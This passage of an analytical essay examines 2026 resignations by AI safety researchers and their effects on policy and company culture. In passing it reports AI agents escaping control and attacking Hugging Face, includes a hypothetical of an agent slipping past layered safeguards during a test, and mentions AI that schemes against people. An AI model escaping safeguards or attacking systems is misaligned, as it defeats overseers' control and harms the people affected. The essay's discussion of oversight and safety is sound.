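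His financial interests, if anything, make him more believable. He left Anthropic before the six months employees must stay for their shares to vest, so he kept none. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, and that stake could lose value if his warning slowed the industry.

### Joe Benton and the view from outside

Benton left Anthropic about two weeks before he explained why, and he wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more. His biggest worry is secrecy. Benton thinks a company could lose control of its systems, or start improving them extraordinarily fast, without the public ever finding out. He doubts that politicians will restrain AI while only the companies can see how advanced it is.

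Benton asks for less than Coxon, who thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Benton would count it as a success if progress merely continued at today's pace. He thinks engineers can build the tools for this, but says companies lack "legal cover" to restrain themselves together. A week later, chatbot subscribers filed their antitrust suit over the industry's talk of slowing down. The suit may well fail, but it showed that the legal risk he described is real.

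Benton also wants companies to disclose how quickly their models are improving and to report near misses as well as accidents. He argues that their safety frameworks should meet a minimum standard and that independent assessors should verify this. California's SB 53 falls well short of these proposals because it lets a company write a weak framework and doesn't require an audit.

METR can provide some of that checking, but only where companies cooperate, as OpenAI did after the break-in. At Anthropic, Benton could see the newest models as part of his job. At METR he will be freer to criticise the companies but will need their permission for access, so his work will depend partly on sympathetic people staying in jobs like the one he left.

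### David Robinson and the broken culture

Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve major releases, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese technology article. He had been at the company for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees.

Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay at length, by way of TechCrunch's report. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems, then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection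 and slow, careful planning. He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of making aeroplanes or reactors safe.

Some invented numbers show why he puts culture ahead of rules. Suppose an agent has to get past three safeguards to escape from a test, and each safeguard fails one time in twenty. If they fail independently, the agent escapes once in 8,000 tests. But if staff rush one test in twenty so badly that none of the safeguards works, the agent escapes about once in twenty tests, however many safeguards the company adds.

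The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Operators of airports and power plants know what an accident looks like and have decades of records to learn from, while Robinson says the AI industry's measures of whether a model shares human values are "coarse". Nuclear engineers could probably have helped OpenAI isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it is less clear how they would find out a model's actual goals. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson also wants a new science of controlling autonomous AI, so he evidently doesn't think methods borrowed from other industries are enough.

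OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down". OpenAI had confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared. The cancellation shows that OpenAI does sometimes slow down, but Robinson's complaint is about relying on trial and error. OpenAI built the model, tested it shortly before launch and found that it was unsafe. Trial and error worked well in this case, but Robinson is worried about what happens when the last test misses a problem.

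He also considered whether he should have stayed to fight for change. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to discuss big changes, let alone make them. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company. His account is discouraging about how much influence insiders have, because Robinson had a senior safety job and doesn't describe anyone ordering him to be quiet.

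Some readers were suspicious of Robinson's motives. 爱范儿 quotes one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own. Disclosure would be useful, mostly to show how much money speaking out had cost him, but a critic who has sold all his shares may still be right.

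### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 2 October, the day before Robinson's essay appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. A spokesperson said the company had ended their employment for breaking its policies on access to sensitive information. According to the statement, which 爱范儿 reproduces in Chinese, an investigation had confirmed that the three handled such information outside the approved procedures and damaged the trust that OpenAI's work depends on.

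The statement did not identify the information. Joshua Achiam, who had publicly criticised OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 and left the company in July 2026, thought it should have said more. He agreed that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but thought the kind of information involved was crucial to whether such a drastic step was justified. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

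### Evan Hubinger, who agreed and stayed

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger, who kept his job, added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that finding one was not clearly on track.

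Hubinger said publicly that his department had not solved the problem it exists to solve. Victor DeNoble had nothing like this freedom and could not even answer his own company president's question about nicotine.

Hubinger was saying this before it became fashionable. Ten months earlier, he
had adapted an internal Anthropic document for the public as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025; "evhub" is his LessWrong username). He wrote that most current models were pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. He thanked Benton, Jan Leike and Jared Kaplan, among others, for their comments, so some of the most senior people at the company had apparently discussed these worries with him. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says Hubinger means what he says about the odds.

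Even so, it isn't clear that Hubinger risked much, because his chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already given odds similar to Hubinger's estimate. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026), Amodei also said of Coxon's resignation, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He then published a plan to keep building. The post concludes that Coxon and Amodei had never disagreed about the facts.

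Investors did not seem to mind the admissions either. Anthropic listed its shares ten weeks later at a valuation about 55% higher than in May. The admissions clearly did not ruin the valuation, though it might have been higher still if everyone at the company had sounded more optimistic.

An admission like Hubinger's could well have ruined a cigarette company, which smokers were already suing, but nobody can sue Anthropic over an extinction that has not happened. Hubinger is freer to speak than DeNoble was, partly because Anthropic has a more open culture and partly because his admission creates much less legal trouble.

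A company is more likely to suppress details of what has already gone wrong than general warnings about the future. California alleges that OpenAI kept quiet about most of the times it lost control of agents, even though Sam Altman and his colleagues spoke openly about the risk that AI could end the world. Outsiders could judge how freely a company's staff can speak by asking whether they can publish a list of last month's accidents.

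The News International reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher who became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, put the risk of extinction from AI smarter than humans at about 50%. Such estimates are hard to use because they are personal judgements that nobody can test in advance. But they show that people who know the technology well are frightened, which would be useful to a legislator who had assumed that only outsiders worry.

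### Yoshua Bengio asks researchers to leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He begins by admitting that for years he played down colleagues' arguments that AI might be dangerous, because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the risks were remote and that somebody else would find a solution in time. He calls this "motivated reasoning", which means believing what one must to keep doing what one enjoys. He could no longer reason this way after he saw ChatGPT.

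Bengio's testimony is useful because he was a professor and fooled himself even without a large holding of shares in an AI company. A researcher at Anthropic has the same love of the work and also a fortune at stake. She can't easily tell whether she stays because her reasons are good or because leaving would be painful.

Bengio says he isn't condemning those who stay. He grants there are "real reasons to continue", especially their access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thinks safety work at the companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He also has little faith in the companies' leaders. Altman and Amodei spoke alongside him at the UN Security Council the week before and gave speeches that he says were very similar to his own, but he thinks their actions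 don't match what they said.

He also doesn't expect governments to regulate AI in time. He recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to place nuclear weapons under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. If governments and chief executives won't stop the AI race, he sees only the employees left to do it. He quotes Coxon's remark to *Time* that many of them had accepted the race as inevitable and put their heads down.

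Bengio's advice isn't neutral, because he is recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025. LawZero is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. He writes that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and that it lacks time and "people like you".

Bengio doesn't hide this interest, and it can't explain why he began to worry, because he changed his mind before he had it. But he has good reason to apply his own warning to himself, since a man who has devoted the rest of his career to an alternative will want to believe that it can succeed. Anthropic raised about 400 times as much in its stock market listing as the two governments have promised LawZero. Even if Bengio gets the billions more he hopes for, a researcher who joins him will probably never work with models as capable as those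 at the company she left.

### The case for staying

Hubinger agrees with Bengio about the danger and continues to work at Anthropic. He and others had given many of the arguments for staying there before Bengio published his letter.

Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in the autumn of 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses the move and his views on safety-minded people working at AI companies. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. His job illustrates the difficulty with general advice to leave. Only Anthropic trains Claude, so nobody can shape Claude's character from a university or a non-profit. Benton's work was easier to move, because METR also studies the risks of advanced models.

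Careers advisers have usually argued case by case too, as Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours did in his reply to Remmelt. The same approach makes sense for Bengio's letter because it addresses everyone from safety specialists to people who, like Coxon, make models more capable. Losing a capabilities researcher at least reduces a company's ability to race, but the company may race just as fast, and with less care, after losing a safety researcher.

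Departures also change the balance of opinion among those who stay. In a hypothetical safety team of 100 people, 60 would support delaying a risky release. If 30 of those 60 take Bengio's advice and leave, supporters of the delay become a minority, with 30 of the remaining 70. At Anthropic, where employees vote on certain matters, the loss might affect formal votes as well as arguments with managers.

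People who stay often believe that their company is better than the alternatives. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long, mostly critical LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) concedes that Anthropic's models obviously behave better than OpenAI's in ordinary use, that its commercial success helps it influence policy, and that it has probably improved its competitors' safety practices.

But CA23 thinks that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use up its lead on safety research, and doubts that the lead will last even a month. If that is right, someone who stays in order to be useful at the critical moment may wait years for a pause of a few weeks.

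Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still not be good enough. Bengio and Hubinger could both accept that. An employee who believes good safety work at a careful company might be enough has a strong reason to stay. If she believes no company can solve the problem at this speed, working for the best one achieves much less, and Bengio's request becomes more reasonable. Staying and leaving also both need to remain possible, because outside evaluators need insiders who will argue for letting them in, and insiders are in a stronger position if their managers know that good jobs exist elsewhere.

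### What the resignations changed

The resignations drew a lot of attention. By 13 September, Coxon's announcement had 169 million views on X, according to paddo, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, though a view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. Safety staff had also resigned publicly earlier in 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week of February.

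Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, explains the difference mostly by timing. People had been giving similar warnings for years without much effect. By September, the attack on Hugging Face and an OpenAI breakthrough in mathematics had made the public more willing to listen, and fear spreads easily. Coxon's job may also have helped, since a man who builds the models is harder to dismiss as somebody paid to worry. If Lambert is right, the next researcher to resign may not get the same attention.

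Coxon's announcement led Hubinger and Amodei to answer him, Benton to publish his own reasons earlier than he had planned, and Bengio to quote him. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that within a week the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump dismissed the fears. Coxon probably made the OpenAI and Anthropic heads speak sooner and more plainly, but he didn't give them the idea, because Amodei had signed the Pacing the Frontier statement in July and OpenAI had endorsed it.

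It is much harder to trace any rule or safety measure to the three departures. OpenAI had paused some of its work in August, before any of those who left spoke out. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, and California sued over the break-in. New York and Illinois had already passed their laws.

The hardest case is the accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September, two weeks after Martindale described him as dismissing the fears. TechCrunch called it hastily written, which suggests that somebody felt pressure to act. Some of that pressure may have come from Coxon's resignation, and some may have come from the news about OpenAI's agents, whose activities the company was reporting to more than a hundred institutions at around that time. The accord's promise of outside auditors resembles Benton's request of 11 September, but California's legislators had proposed audits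 two years earlier.

Public alarm didn't guarantee a strong law either. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill leaked that autumn, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law.

The resignations gave the employees little bargaining power inside the companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had told the board what it had to do to keep them. Coxon and Benton don't describe making any demand that their managers refused, and Robinson says that he and his colleagues rarely had time to formulate one. They had already left when the public heard their reasons, so their managers could no longer make concessions to keep them.
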